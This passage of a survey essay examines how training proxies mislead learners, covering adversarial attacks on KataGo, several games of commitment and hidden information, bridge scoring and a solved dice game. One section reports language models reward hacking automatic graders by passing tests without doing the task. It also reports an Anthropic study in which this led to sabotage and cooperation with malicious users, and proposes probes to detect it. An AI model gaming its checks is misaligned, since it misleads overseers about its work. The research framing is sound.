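| Nine rounds, a different adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

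All the attacks in the table used rings. A separate adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit, a previously unknown weakness.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions instead of 4,096. The two defences that trained on attacks also worked well against those attacks. The nine-round network beat all the adversaries from its earlier rounds, but lost to new ones that changed the size of the ring, its position or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to stop.

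This suggests that the networks learned about particular rings, not what the rings have in common. It also shows that the remedy used in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels, does not always work in other settings. It was enough in CoinRun perhaps because looking for a visible coin is a simple alternative to running right. Judging the safety of any ring of stones is harder, and a network can reduce its losses by recognising each familiar kind of ring.

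The vision transformer's failure counts against the idea that convolution causes the problem. The original adversary, which had never played against a vision transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and blind spots may never be pushed to explore the positions it misjudges.

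Network design may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduces ResTNet, which alternates transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones. Its error in recognising circular patterns was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the standard design, and an adversary program's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. These figures are encouraging, but a new adversary trained against ResTNet itself is a harder test. Tseng and colleagues' first two defences also looked strong before they faced adversaries trained specifically against them.

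They propose training against a much larger collection of attacks, which would require ways to find attacks with less computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggest methods that train a varied population of players instead of a single one. Both proposals would change what the program has to be good at, whereas longer self-play would only continue the same training.

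### Language models and their graders

In Go, the score and the outcome eventually agree, because a program that never lost to anyone would have to handle rings of stones correctly. With other proxies, a learner can keep improving its score even when that score doesn't match the outcome, as a simple learner does in the dice game described later.

This problem arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic grader. For a programming task, the grader might run a set of tests on the model's code. Code that passes the tests usually works, but a model can sometimes pass them without actually doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

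METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reported reward hacking by leading models. A model that reward hacks gets a successful score from the grader without achieving the intended result, so an evaluation that counts the attempt as a success overstates what the model can do.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to exploit the graders. It also started to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

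After safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style evaluations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective, which fits the experiments on variety. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack.

That last result is especially relevant to representations because the rewarded behaviour did not determine what the models had learned. Two models could earn reward in the same way and generalise very differently. The study is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training has these effects, because the researchers first taught the model about reward hacking.

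### The grader, the outcome or both

A model that exploits a grader may represent only what the grader rewards. Or it may also represent whether its work is good, but follow the grader when the two conflict. Its score cannot show which is the case, and an ordinary probe may not either.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 900 work and pass the tests, 60 pass without working, and 40 do neither. A probe that detected only whether a program would pass would be right about whether it worked 94% of the time. On a set of passing programs, half of them working and half broken, the same probe would be right half the time. A probe that did clearly better on a new set chosen the same way would be evidence that the model's internal state contains information about whether a program works, not only about whether it will pass.

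Asking the model whether its program works would be less reliable, since Sobotka and colleagues found that language models' answers were often less accurate than probes of their internal states.

Researchers could find out which information the model uses by varying the grader and the task separately. They could keep the user's request the same and change whether the model is told that the tests cover a certain feature, then keep the tests the same and change whether the user needs the feature. If the model writes the feature only when the tests cover it, its output depends on the grader. If a probe could also detect that the untested programs were broken, the model would be encoding the outcome but basing its output on the grader, much like the hospital system trained on log loss.

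Researchers could also test this by editing the model's internal state. If changing the feature for "will pass" altered the code the model writes, but changing the feature for "works" did not, that would suggest that the model encodes whether code works without acting on it. The second edit could also have no effect because the model stores the same information elsewhere. A developer might correct a model that represents both features by changing how it makes decisions, but a model that represents only "will pass" would first need training that rewards it for telling good work from bad.

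All these tests require programs whose quality researchers can establish without the grader. When nobody can check the work, a probe trained on people's judgements may learn to predict what would convince them, which is the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues describe.

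## Games in which a decision binds before the information arrives

A grader scores a program after the model finishes writing it, and a game's result comes after all the moves. By then, more information is available than anyone had when choosing. A player who makes a commitment cannot revise it when that information arrives, so the commitment's value depends on who will know what at each later decision. A proxy computed from the complete record can fail to capture this dependence, because the record doesn't show who knew which facts at the time.

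In the games below, someone has to choose without knowing something that affects what the choice is worth. Binding choices can also be difficult when nothing is hidden, as in the dice game in the next section.

### A commitment that changes the reply

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) treats a commitment as an intervention. In its example, taken from earlier work by Letchford and Conitzer, a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

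| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets 1 more from T than from B, whatever the follower does. If both choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays T, the follower's best reply is L, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader commits to B and the follower knows it, the follower's best reply changes to R, and the leader gets 3.

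To represent this, Mishra and colleagues use causal graphs with an extra variable for each decision, standing for the rule the player follows. An arrow can run from the leader's rule to the follower's. Committing to B means setting the leader's rule from outside, which affects the follower's rule only if the follower learns of it in time. Earlier work on these graphs assumed that either all players see an intervention before choosing their rules or none do. Mishra and colleagues allow any combination of players to see it first.

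If the leader commits to B secretly, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (The paper's text gives 2, but its payoffs give 1.) The leader can also commit to a random choice. If the follower knows that the leader will play T or B with equal chances, L is worth 0.5 on average and R is worth 1, so the follower plays R and the leader averages 3.5. The best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time, which gives the leader an average of about 3.67 if the follower picks R. The follower is indifferent at exactly two thirds, but playing T slightly less often makes R better for the follower and earns the leader almost as much.

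A random commitment works only if the follower learns the probabilities but not the action. A follower who saw the action would answer T with L and B with R.

| What the follower learns before replying | Leader's average from playing B | Leader's average from playing T or B with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the commitment | 1 | 1.5 |
| The probabilities | 3 | 3.5 |
| The action | 3 | 2.5 |

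The leader behaves the same way in every row of a given column. A system that estimated B's value from unannounced trials would correctly find that B yields 1, but it would be wrong about B's payoff after an announcement. These trials would measure the effect of a different intervention, even though randomised trials are usually good evidence about causes.

### A guess that depends on another branch of the game

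A player may also need to know about options that the opponent has already turned down. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, which is worth 0.5 if it shows heads and −0.5 if tails. Otherwise player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 gets −1 if the guess is right and 1 if wrong. Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's.

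Player 2 has to consider the sale price as well as the guess. Let q be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. If player 1 keeps the coin, it is worth 1 − 2q on average when it shows heads and 2q − 1 when it shows tails. The sale price is 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, so player 1 does better by keeping heads if q is below 0.25 and by keeping tails if q is above 0.25.

Player 1 can therefore profit whenever q is not 0.25. If q is above 0.25, player 1 does best by selling heads and keeping tails, for an average of ½(0.5) + ½(2q − 1) = q − 0.25. If q is below 0.25, player 1 does best by keeping heads and selling tails, for an average of 0.25 − q. At q = 0.25, player 1 averages 0, and player 2 can't reduce this further because player 1 can always average 0 by selling every time.

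If the sale prices are swapped, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, the same calculation gives q = 0.75.

| Probability that player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's best average, original prices | Player 1's best average, swapped prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When player 2 guesses, nobody has sold anything, and the payoffs for right and wrong guesses are the same in both versions. The prices still matter because they affect which coins player 1 would keep. A representation of player 2's position that contained only the guess and its payoffs would be identical in the two versions. Player 2 could not use it to keep player 1's average gain across the two versions below 0.25.

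In chess, a player who knows the current position can ignore moves that the opponent could have made earlier but didn't. This fails in games with hidden information, even very small ones like Coin Toss.

### Choosing as if the cards were face up

Perfect Information Monte Carlo is a popular way to play card games too large to solve. The program samples a possible arrangement of the hidden cards, tries each of its available moves, and solves the rest of the game as if everyone could see all the cards. It repeats this for many arrangements and picks the move with the best average. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) analysed such search algorithms using bridge and identified an error known as strategy fusion.

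A player can either take a sure 0.7 or enter a game, guess the face of a hidden coin, and win 1 if the guess is correct. Entering is worth 0.5 on average. But when the program samples heads, the best plan it finds is to enter and say "heads", and when it samples tails, to enter and say "tails". Entering wins 1 in every sample, so the average is 1 however many samples the program takes. The program therefore enters and earns, on average, 0.2 less than if it had taken the sure 0.7.

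The program makes this error only when the guess comes after the move being evaluated, because it scores that move as if the player will know how the coin landed by the time they guess. If the player had to guess immediately, the program would score "heads" as 1 in half the samples and 0 in the rest, which gives the correct average of 0.5.

*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) defines strategy fusion as choosing different strategies in situations the player cannot tell apart. This is nearly the reverse of aliasing, because it relies on distinctions the player will not be able to make.

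The error can also make a move look worse than it is. Arjonilla and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can either leave and lose 0.6, or stay and pick a shape. If the first player stays, the second player replies without seeing the shape. With good play on both sides, staying is worth 0 on average. If a program reveals the shape in each sample, the second player wins every time, so the program values staying at −1 and leaves.

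To reduce strategy fusion, Arjonilla and colleagues delay the point at which the program reveals the hidden information. The program first looks several moves ahead using a method that requires the same strategy in situations the player can't tell apart, then solves the rest of the game with everything visible. In the coin game, looking two moves ahead is enough. They prove that looking further ahead never increases the number of situations with strategy fusion, and that in a finite game some depth removes it completely. However, this number doesn't measure how much each error worsens the result, and looking further ahead requires more samples and computation. In their experiments, the method helped most in games where strategy fusion had a large effect on play.

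Despite these errors, programs that search as if all the cards were visible have done well in several card games. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues) uses artificial game trees to investigate why. It identifies properties of games that predict whether the method will do well, and detects them in real games. This is consistent with the assumption doing little harm in some games, such as those where the hidden cards rarely change the best move or soon become known.

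### Bridge bids scored with all the cards visible

A system's training objective can introduce the same assumption. In bridge, four players in two partnerships have 13 cards each. They start with an auction, where a bid is a promise to win a certain number of tricks, usually with a named suit as trumps. Players can't withdraw their bids. The last bid becomes the contract, and the players then find out whether the side that made it can win the tricks it promised.

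Playing out every hand realistically would make training slow, so researchers often use double-dummy analysis, which calculates how many tricks each side would win if all four players saw every card and played perfectly. *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) scored each possible contract by averaging five such analyses. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained a program on expert bids, then improved it through self-play with double-dummy scores. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) used the double-dummy score as its only reinforcement learning reward, with 12.5 million precomputed deals.

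These programs bid without seeing the other players' cards. The problem is that their reward is calculated as if everyone will see those cards immediately afterwards.

An example with bridge's standard scores shows how this could lead to a bad bid. A partnership can win all 13 tricks with spades as trumps, but only if it guesses correctly which opponent has the queen. The two opponents are equally likely to have it, and a wrong guess loses one trick. The scores below are for a side that is not "vulnerable", a status that raises some bonuses and penalties.

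| Contract | Score if the guess is right | Score if it is wrong | Average with a real guess | Double-dummy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six spades (12 tricks) | 1,010 | 980 | 995 | 1,010 |
| Seven spades (13 tricks) | 1,510 | −50 | 730 | 1,510 |

Double-dummy analysis assumes that declarer can see all four hands and so always finds the queen, which makes seven spades worth 500 points more than six. In real play declarer has to guess where the queen is, and six spades is better by 265 points on average. Averaging the analysis over more deals would not help, because it would assume that declarer finds the queen in every one.

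If training is sure to preserve only what the objective rewards, a network trained on double-dummy scores may not learn to distinguish a partnership with 13 certain tricks from one that needs a guess for the last trick. The two partnerships should bid differently, but they get the same double-dummy scores, so the proxy does not reward telling them apart. It also does not reward hiding information from the defenders to help in the card play, because double-dummy scoring assumes they know every card. Concealment can affect the reward only through the opponents' bids.

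*Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* says that double-dummy results are usually close to real ones, especially for professionals, because players exchange information during the auction. This is a plausible reason to expect a small average gap, but not a measurement of it.

A small average difference would also be weaker support than it seems, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Defenders have to guess too, so double-dummy analysis underrates some contracts and overrates others. If it overrated half the contracts by one trick and underrated the other half by one, the average difference would be zero, but a program could still bid too high on the first half and too low on the second. A better test would compare the contracts chosen under each kind of scoring and measure how many points the double-dummy choices lose when played by people who cannot see all the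 cards.

### Imitating lucky successes

A learner trained only on records of what happened can make a related mistake. In return-conditioned learning, a network receives a situation and a desired total reward, called a return, and learns to predict what past agents did in that situation when they got that return. The user then asks for a high return, and the network acts as the agents who got one did. Decision Transformer is the best-known system of this kind.

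*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how conditioning a policy on a target return fails when returns depend partly on chance. In its example, an agent chooses once between two gambles and a safe action that always pays 1, and the training data contain each action equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, so its other outcomes must average −6.

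Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Of the records with that return, two thirds come from the safe action and one third from the gamble. A network that chooses actions in these proportions gets an average return of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5), or about −0.17, even though the safe action guarantees a return of 1. Unlimited data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

The records with a return of 1 mislead the network because they leave out every failed gamble. In those records the gamble always succeeds, but someone who sets the action to "gamble" will succeed only half the time. Paster and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited data and a network that remembers the whole history, conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it only if knowing that an agent reached the goal does not change the probabilities of what the environment did.

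The experiments also used versions of the puzzle game 2048 and of Connect Four. The Connect Four opponent played optimally, except for a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. Half the training games came from a strong player and half from one that kept dropping pieces into that column in case the opponent failed to block. In 2048, the return-conditioned network reached the target tile only about 60% of the time, and increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps made no difference. The Connect Four result is unclear because the paper gives the network's best average score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. A simpler network scored 0.24.

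Paster and colleagues' alternative, called ESPER, groups records so that a record's group does not help predict the environment's random events. It labels each record with its group's average return and trains the network on those labels. In the gambling example, the groups could correspond to the three actions. The gamble's successes would then be labeled −2.5, and a request for a return of 1 would select the safe action. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048, each out of a maximum of 1. It depends on learning a good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be unstable.

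*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) defends the basic method. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what people want to maximise, and argues that when the two agree, imitating successes is a cautious way to improve a policy. The gambling example partly supports this. Imitation raises the chance of a return of 1 from 50% in the training data to 83%. The first result is poor because one round of imitation is too cautious, and further rounds fix it. If the network then collected new data and imitated its own successes, it would choose the safe action 80% of the time and average 0.3. A third round would raise the average to about 0.61.

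More training rounds would not help if the user asked for the wrong return. If a gamble returns 5 half the time and loses 15 otherwise, and no other action ever returns 5, a network asked for 5 would always choose the gamble and would average −5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the general problem that asking for a high return favours actions whose best outcomes are very good, even if their averages are poor.

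### Public belief states

The errors in the last few examples come from valuing a choice using information that the decision-maker did not have at the time. One remedy is to make beliefs part of the position. A public belief state does this by combining everything that all the players have seen with the probabilities that an observer who knew their strategies would assign to each player's private information.

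In Coin Toss, this gives player 1's strategies their correct values. If player 1 keeps the coin only when it lands tails, the observer knows that a kept coin landed tails, and player 2 can know it too. Player 1 then averages ½(0.5) + ½(−1) = −0.25. If player 1 keeps heads and tails equally often, keeping the coin reveals nothing about how it landed, and the average is 0. No strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. The value of keeping a coin therefore depends on how often player 1 would have kept it if it had landed the other way, which player 1's coin alone is not enough to determine.

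DeepStack (2017) and ReBeL (2020) are poker programs that use neural networks to estimate values from beliefs about the hidden cards. This lets them search a limited number of moves ahead without assuming that those cards will be revealed.

A player can know the right probabilities and still not know how to act. When player 1 plays optimally in Coin Toss, a coin that player 1 keeps is equally likely to show heads or tails, under both the original and the swapped sale prices. Given that belief, every guess is equally good for player 2. But only one probability of guessing heads prevents player 1 from profiting by changing strategy, and it is 0.25 with the original prices and 0.75 with the swapped ones. Player 2 could therefore act perfectly on an accurate belief and still be easy to exploit, whereas the language models described earlier often failed to act on accurate beliefs about their opponents.

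Brown and Sandholm show how badly a program can go wrong when it improves one part of a rough strategy for the whole game. In their starting strategy, player 1 keeps the coin three quarters of the time when it lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, which loses as much as a wrong guess. If player 2 assumes player 1 follows this strategy, a kept coin has a 60% chance of being heads, so player 2's best reply is always to guess heads. Player 1 can then sell the coin whenever it lands heads and keep it whenever it lands tails.

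| How player 2 chooses a guess | Probability of guessing heads | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Original rough strategy | 0.50, with 0.25 for forfeiting | 0.50 |
| Best reply to the assumed beliefs | 1 | 0.75 |
| Best improvement that ignores the sale | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Solution that includes the sale | 0.25 | 0 |

The strategy in the second row is worse than the one it was supposed to improve. Safer methods also track what player 1 could have earned against the original strategy, and choose guesses that do not let player 1 earn more. The method in the third row maximises the smallest improvement over those amounts but still does not account for the sale. Brown and Sandholm's own method accounts for what player 1 could have earned in other branches, which gives the last row. (Their text gives 0.75 here, but that is the answer for the swapped prices.) These techniques were a key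 part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Tracking beliefs takes a lot of computation. In Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, and a public belief state includes a probability for each hand of each player. A bridge player's 13 cards can form about 635 billion hands, too many for a program to simply list. The probabilities also depend on the players' strategies, so they change whenever training changes a strategy. A double-dummy solver considers only one deal at a time, which explains much of its appeal as a proxy.

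### Exploitability as a test

A program's exploitability is easier to interpret than its average score against familiar opponents. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) defines exploitability for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It is the average result that the best possible opponent would get against the program, playing half the games in each role. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts as 1, the exploitability of always playing rock is 1 and that of choosing at random is 0.

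This opponent knows the program's strategy but not its hidden cards or moves, and must choose with the information a real player would have at each point. The test therefore preserves the order in which information arrives, unlike double-dummy analysis.

Matches between programs can be misleading because program A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A program that always plays rock beats one that always plays scissors, but both are as exploitable as possible. Many researchers have relied on matches because exact exploitability is hard to compute in large games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, each with millions of situations that a player can distinguish.

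Four of these games, versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex, show how much it matters whether a blind choice is binding. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Players in all four games cannot see each other's pieces, so they sometimes choose an occupied cell. A player who does this picks another cell under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules. The table gives the first player's average result when both sides play optimally, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

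| Game | Classical rules | Abrupt rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hex with hidden pieces | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Tic-tac-toe with hidden pieces | 0.67 | 0.55 |

In Hex with hidden pieces, the first player can always win under the classical rules but wins only about 69% of games under the abrupt rules. Both sets of rules hide the same pieces, and under both, a player who tries an occupied cell learns that an opponent's piece is there. The player then keeps the turn under the classical rules but loses it under the abrupt ones.

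Rudolph and colleagues used the five games to compare training methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust a strategy directly, making actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. Many researchers believed that these methods did not work well in games with hidden information, because in self-play a change in one player's strategy can change the other's best reply, so the strategies may cycle. Researchers therefore developed more specialised methods, some of which repeatedly train a best reply to earlier strategies. Others are based on counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces a player's regret separately in each situation the player can distinguish.

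Across 7,000 training runs, no specialised method outperformed the general policy-gradient methods, which performed about equally well. Most specialised methods did clearly worse, although two came close in some games. Rudolph and colleagues rewarded random play more strongly than is usual for policy-gradient methods, and they suggest that poor settings may explain the weak results in earlier comparisons.

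They also warn against concluding too much, because four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and they stopped every run at 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would continue to improve. Their results show that learning from the final outcomes of games can produce relatively unexploitable strategies without an explicit calculation of beliefs, but not whether the networks learned to encode beliefs anyway. Researchers could find out by training probes on the networks' internal states, using the exact probabilities that can be calculated in games of this size.

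Exploitability can't be calculated exactly for a game as large as Go, so the attacks on KataGo could only give a lower limit for it. It is also less useful when players' interests partly agree, because the worst possible opponent may be the wrong one to prepare for. In Mishra and colleagues' game, T guarantees the leader at least 2, while B guarantees only 1, so a worst-case test would favour T. But a self-interested follower who knows that the leader has committed to B will choose the reply that gives the leader 3.

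## A solved dice game with irrevocable choices

In the Philosopher's Stone Dice Game (PSDG), both players can see everything, and chance plays no part after the opening rolls. Rob McCormack, an independent researcher, designed the game partly in response to public discussion of AI risk and self-publishes it on a website, *Philosopher's Stone Dice Game*. The game is small enough for an exact solver to compute the true value of every position.

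McCormack uses the game to argue that a learner can miss what decides an outcome even when nothing is hidden, and that perfect calculation does not protect a player who stops calculating too early. His published results support the second argument much better than the first.

### The draft, the gift and the scoring

Each player has a reference die showing a number from 1 to 5. The players roll six more dice and take turns picking them, starting with player A, until each has three. A player who picks a die keeps its top face up and chooses which side faces the front, and can't change this later. Opposite faces of a die add up to 7, so a die showing 4 can have 1, 2, 5 or 6 in front.

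Each player then gives one of the three dice to the opponent and chooses a new front for it. If a number appears more than once among the tops of the player's three dice and the reference die, the player must give away a die showing the lowest repeated number. Otherwise the player can give away any of the three.

A die scores a point if its top is 6 or matches its owner's reference die. After the first scoring, the players roll each die forward so that its front becomes its top, and score again. The higher total wins. If the totals are equal, the players turn their reference dice up to three times and rescore after each turn. A game that is still tied is a draw.

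Suppose a player's reference die and one of the dice the player drafted both show 4 on top. The drafted die scores in both phases if its front face is 6, but only in the first phase if its front face is 2.

The difference can change the best move. Suppose the player has two dice showing 4 and one showing 5, and so must give away a 4. The player will choose a new front for whichever 4 they give away, so both are worth the same to the opponent. The player should therefore keep the one with 6 in front, which could be either the left die or the right. A network given only the tops receives the same input in both cases, so it can't do better than giving away the wrong die half the time. More training won't fix this aliasing while the fronts are missing from its input.

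Everyone at the table can see the fronts, so in PSDG's *Rules in brief* McCormack describes the problem as a matter of what a policy's inputs include. He distinguishes this from poker, where some cards are hidden.

The gift rule also makes the number of scoring dice a poor guide during the draft. If the player had only one die showing 4, and no lower number was repeated, the player would have to give that die away before it scored. In PSDG's notes on AI safety, McCormack reports a related test in which he recorded A's second pick as a 6 regardless of what it showed. A 6 always scores, but this change reduced A's share of wins by about 21 percentage points with six dice on the board, and raised it by 1.4 points with four.

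### A bandit whose best choice becomes its worst

McCormack's simplest demonstration is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and observes the reward for each choice. It leaves out the draft and the gift. In PSDG's *Mortal vs Oracle*, the options are three dice. During training, the reward depends on the top face of the chosen die, but a later tiebreak scores the bottom face. Opposite faces add up to 7, so the best die in training, the one with the highest top face, has the lowest bottom face. The learner correctly estimates that die's training reward as 1.00, keeps choosing it, and loses the tiebreak.

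Training makes this learner worse at the tiebreak. A learner that chose at random would pick the best die a third of the time, but the trained one never does. McCormack concludes that more optimisation of the wrong objective makes the failure worse. In this game, that holds only until the learner has found the highest top, after which further training changes nothing.

The demonstration is weak evidence about representations because the learner only keeps a running average of the reward from each die. It has no network and computes no internal state from an input, so there is nothing to probe. McCormack calls the result a representation failure, but a learner that encoded the top faces could choose correctly by subtracting each from 7, much as the earlier system trained to name a bit could name its opposite by reversing its answer. The bandit has the wrong objective, and its failure doesn't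 show what a learned representation would leave out.

McCormack chose a later score that reverses the order of the training rewards, so any method that maximised the training reward would fail. The code for the demonstration is not in the public repository, but a programmer could write something similar in a few lines from the description.

### A plan that one changed face defeats

The full game is a better test of commitment. From an opening position, the solver works out a line of best play for both sides, including which die A will give away and what front it will have. A can then keep to this plan and make that gift whatever B has done in the meantime, or re-solve and make the best gift for the dice now on the table.

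PSDG's *Blunder wins (worked example)* follows one opening in which the difference decides the game. Only one die is left for B's last pick, so B chooses only its front. On the solver's line, B chooses 2. The rule on repeated numbers then forces A to give away a die showing 2, so A chooses only its front, which is 1.

In the test, B chooses 3 instead. B's reference die shows 3, so this earns B a point in the second phase and ties the totals at 1–1. The tiebreak then turns B's reference die to 1. The die that A gave away now has 1 on top, so it scores for B, and B wins.

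McCormack reports that A wins this game by re-solving. Working through the rules shows that A needs to put 4 in front of the gift instead of 1. This ties the first step of the tiebreak, and A wins the second 1–0.

| Front of B's last die | A's gift has 1 in front | A's gift has 4 in front |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as on the solver's line | A wins | A wins |
| 3 | B wins | A wins |

A gift with 4 in front wins whichever front B chooses, including the two not in the table. A fixed plan could therefore have been completely safe in this opening. Both gifts win on the solver's line, so that calculation gave no reason to choose the safer one.

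B loses to correct play after any of the four possible fronts, so choosing 3 leaves B no worse off, although McCormack calls it a blunder. It is also the only choice that beats A's planned gift.

### Five thousand openings

McCormack then tested 5,000 random openings in which B's last pick departed at random from the solver's line. When the gifts were sequential, B saw A's gift before replying. When they were simultaneous, both players revealed their gifts together.

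| B's last pick | How A chooses a gift | Order of gifts | Games B won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the solver's line | Fixed plan | Sequential | 427 (8.5%) |
| Off the solver's line | Fixed plan | Simultaneous | 347 (6.9%) |
| Off the solver's line | Re-solving | Either | 287 (5.7%) |
| Optimal | Optimal | – | 399 (8.0%) |

When A chose a gift by a fixed plan instead of re-solving, A lost 140 more games if B could see the gift first and 60 more if B couldn't. In Mishra and colleagues' game, a leader gained by announcing a commitment because it changed the follower's reply. But the dice game is zero-sum, so B can only use advance knowledge of the gift against A.

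McCormack also compares the fixed plans with optimal play on both sides. Relative to this baseline, B wins 28 more games in the sequential fixed-plan row and 52 fewer in the simultaneous one. In PSDG's technical summary, he incorrectly writes that B wins more often than the baseline in both rows.

The 28 games are also the small difference between two larger effects. Departing from the solver's line reduced B's wins by 112 overall, and A's fixed plan then added 140. B's picks were random, so a different set might change that difference noticeably.

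The technical summary opens with the claim that "An exact solver can lose to a worse opponent". The wins against re-solving are poor support for this claim, because 284 of the 287 came from the 399 openings where B can force a win. In these games, B was already winning before the last pick and still won against A's best reply. Judged by the result, the pick was a different way to win rather than a mistake.

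The other three wins came from openings the solver had scored as won for A. McCormack traces them to two of the solver's routines, which give different answers for B's best last pick, and treats this as a fault to investigate. Three games in 5,000 barely affect the rates, but an exact solver's routines should give the same answer, so anyone who wants to measure regret with it should resolve the mismatch first.

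Random picks probably understate how easily an opponent could exploit a fixed plan. For PSDG's *Fixed-board blunder enumeration*, McCormack tried every last pick B could make in 2,000 openings. The fixed plan did worse than re-solving after only about 5% of the departures from the solver's line, but about 13% of openings had at least one departure where it did worse. An opponent who knew A's plan could look for those departures, much as the adversary programs learned to find positions that KataGo misjudged.

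A loses the extra games by settling on the gift before B's last pick. The gift isn't binding until A makes it, so the rules would have let A wait. The rules do make the draft picks binding, but the solver chooses A's picks by considering every reply B could make. If an opening is won for A, those picks and re-solving are enough to win it.

### McCormack's replies

In PSDG's *FAQ*, McCormack answers the objection that the fixed plan is a straw man because a player with a solver could just use it again. He replies that he doesn't claim everyone deploys systems this way. He chose the comparison to isolate the loss from not recalculating, and he notes that real systems do reuse stored responses and old plans. This is a good defence of the measurement, but the 8.5% depends on this game and these picks, so it doesn't indicate how often a stale plan would fail elsewhere.

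One objection is that game theorists already know about the difference between fixed plans and re-solving. He agrees that the theme is old and claims only to have put exact counts on it in a small public game. PSDG's *Related work* describes the novelty as a combination of familiar problems. He calls the objection that he built the bandit to fail "partly fair", and says he did so deliberately to separate the proxy from what later decides the result.

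Another objection is that leaving out the fronts is just a poor choice of input features. McCormack again partly agrees, but answers that a training setup may never require a network to represent the fronts, so the network may treat positions that differ under the rules as the same. This prediction is reasonable, but he has not published results for any network trained on the full game.

PSDG's guide for readers defends the absence of trained agents, comparing the solver to a microscope and denying that it is a placeholder for them. Its answer to what a dice game proves about the most advanced AI models is "Nothing, directly." The solver is enough to measure how much worse a fixed plan performs, but measuring what a learner encodes requires a learner.

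PSDG's closest test of an ordinary player is a hand-written rule, described in its notes on machine learning. B puts 6 in front of a die whenever the rules allow it, and A plays optimally. B won only 4 of 500 games, although it could have won from 24 of the openings with perfect play. But B also applied the rule to the dice it gave A, so it often gave A a die that was certain to score in the second phase. Even a learner trained only to maximize its own score might avoid that mistake.

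In the FAQ, McCormack denies having proved that scale or human oversight can't solve such problems, but he also writes that the failure persists even with perfect optimisation, perfect knowledge of the rules and complete visibility. His results don't support that claim. A player who re-solves has all three and, apart from the three disputed games, loses only openings that were lost from the start. He also didn't test human supervisors. In the worked example, a supervisor who could rerun the solver after B's last pick would have corrected the gift.

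### An experiment with trained networks

McCormack lists as an open question whether learners can discover the game's less obvious rules when their reward emphasises the first phase. Other researchers could test this with the Python solver, benchmark files and scripts in McCormack's public repository, which the MIT licence allows them to reuse.

Part of this design has a precedent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which built small environments where agents receive one reward while researchers score them with a performance function hidden from the agents. An advantage of the dice game is that a solver can also measure how much worse each move is than the best one available.

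The experiment needs four kinds of network with the same design, each trained several times from different random starting weights.

| Training reward | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in first-phase scores | Tops only | How well can a network do with neither the right reward nor the fronts? |
| Difference in first-phase scores | Tops and fronts | Does a network keep fronts that its reward ignores? |
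| Final result | Tops only | How much do missing inputs cost when the reward is right? |
| Final result | Tops and fronts | Does a network learn to encode and use the fronts when it has a reason to? |

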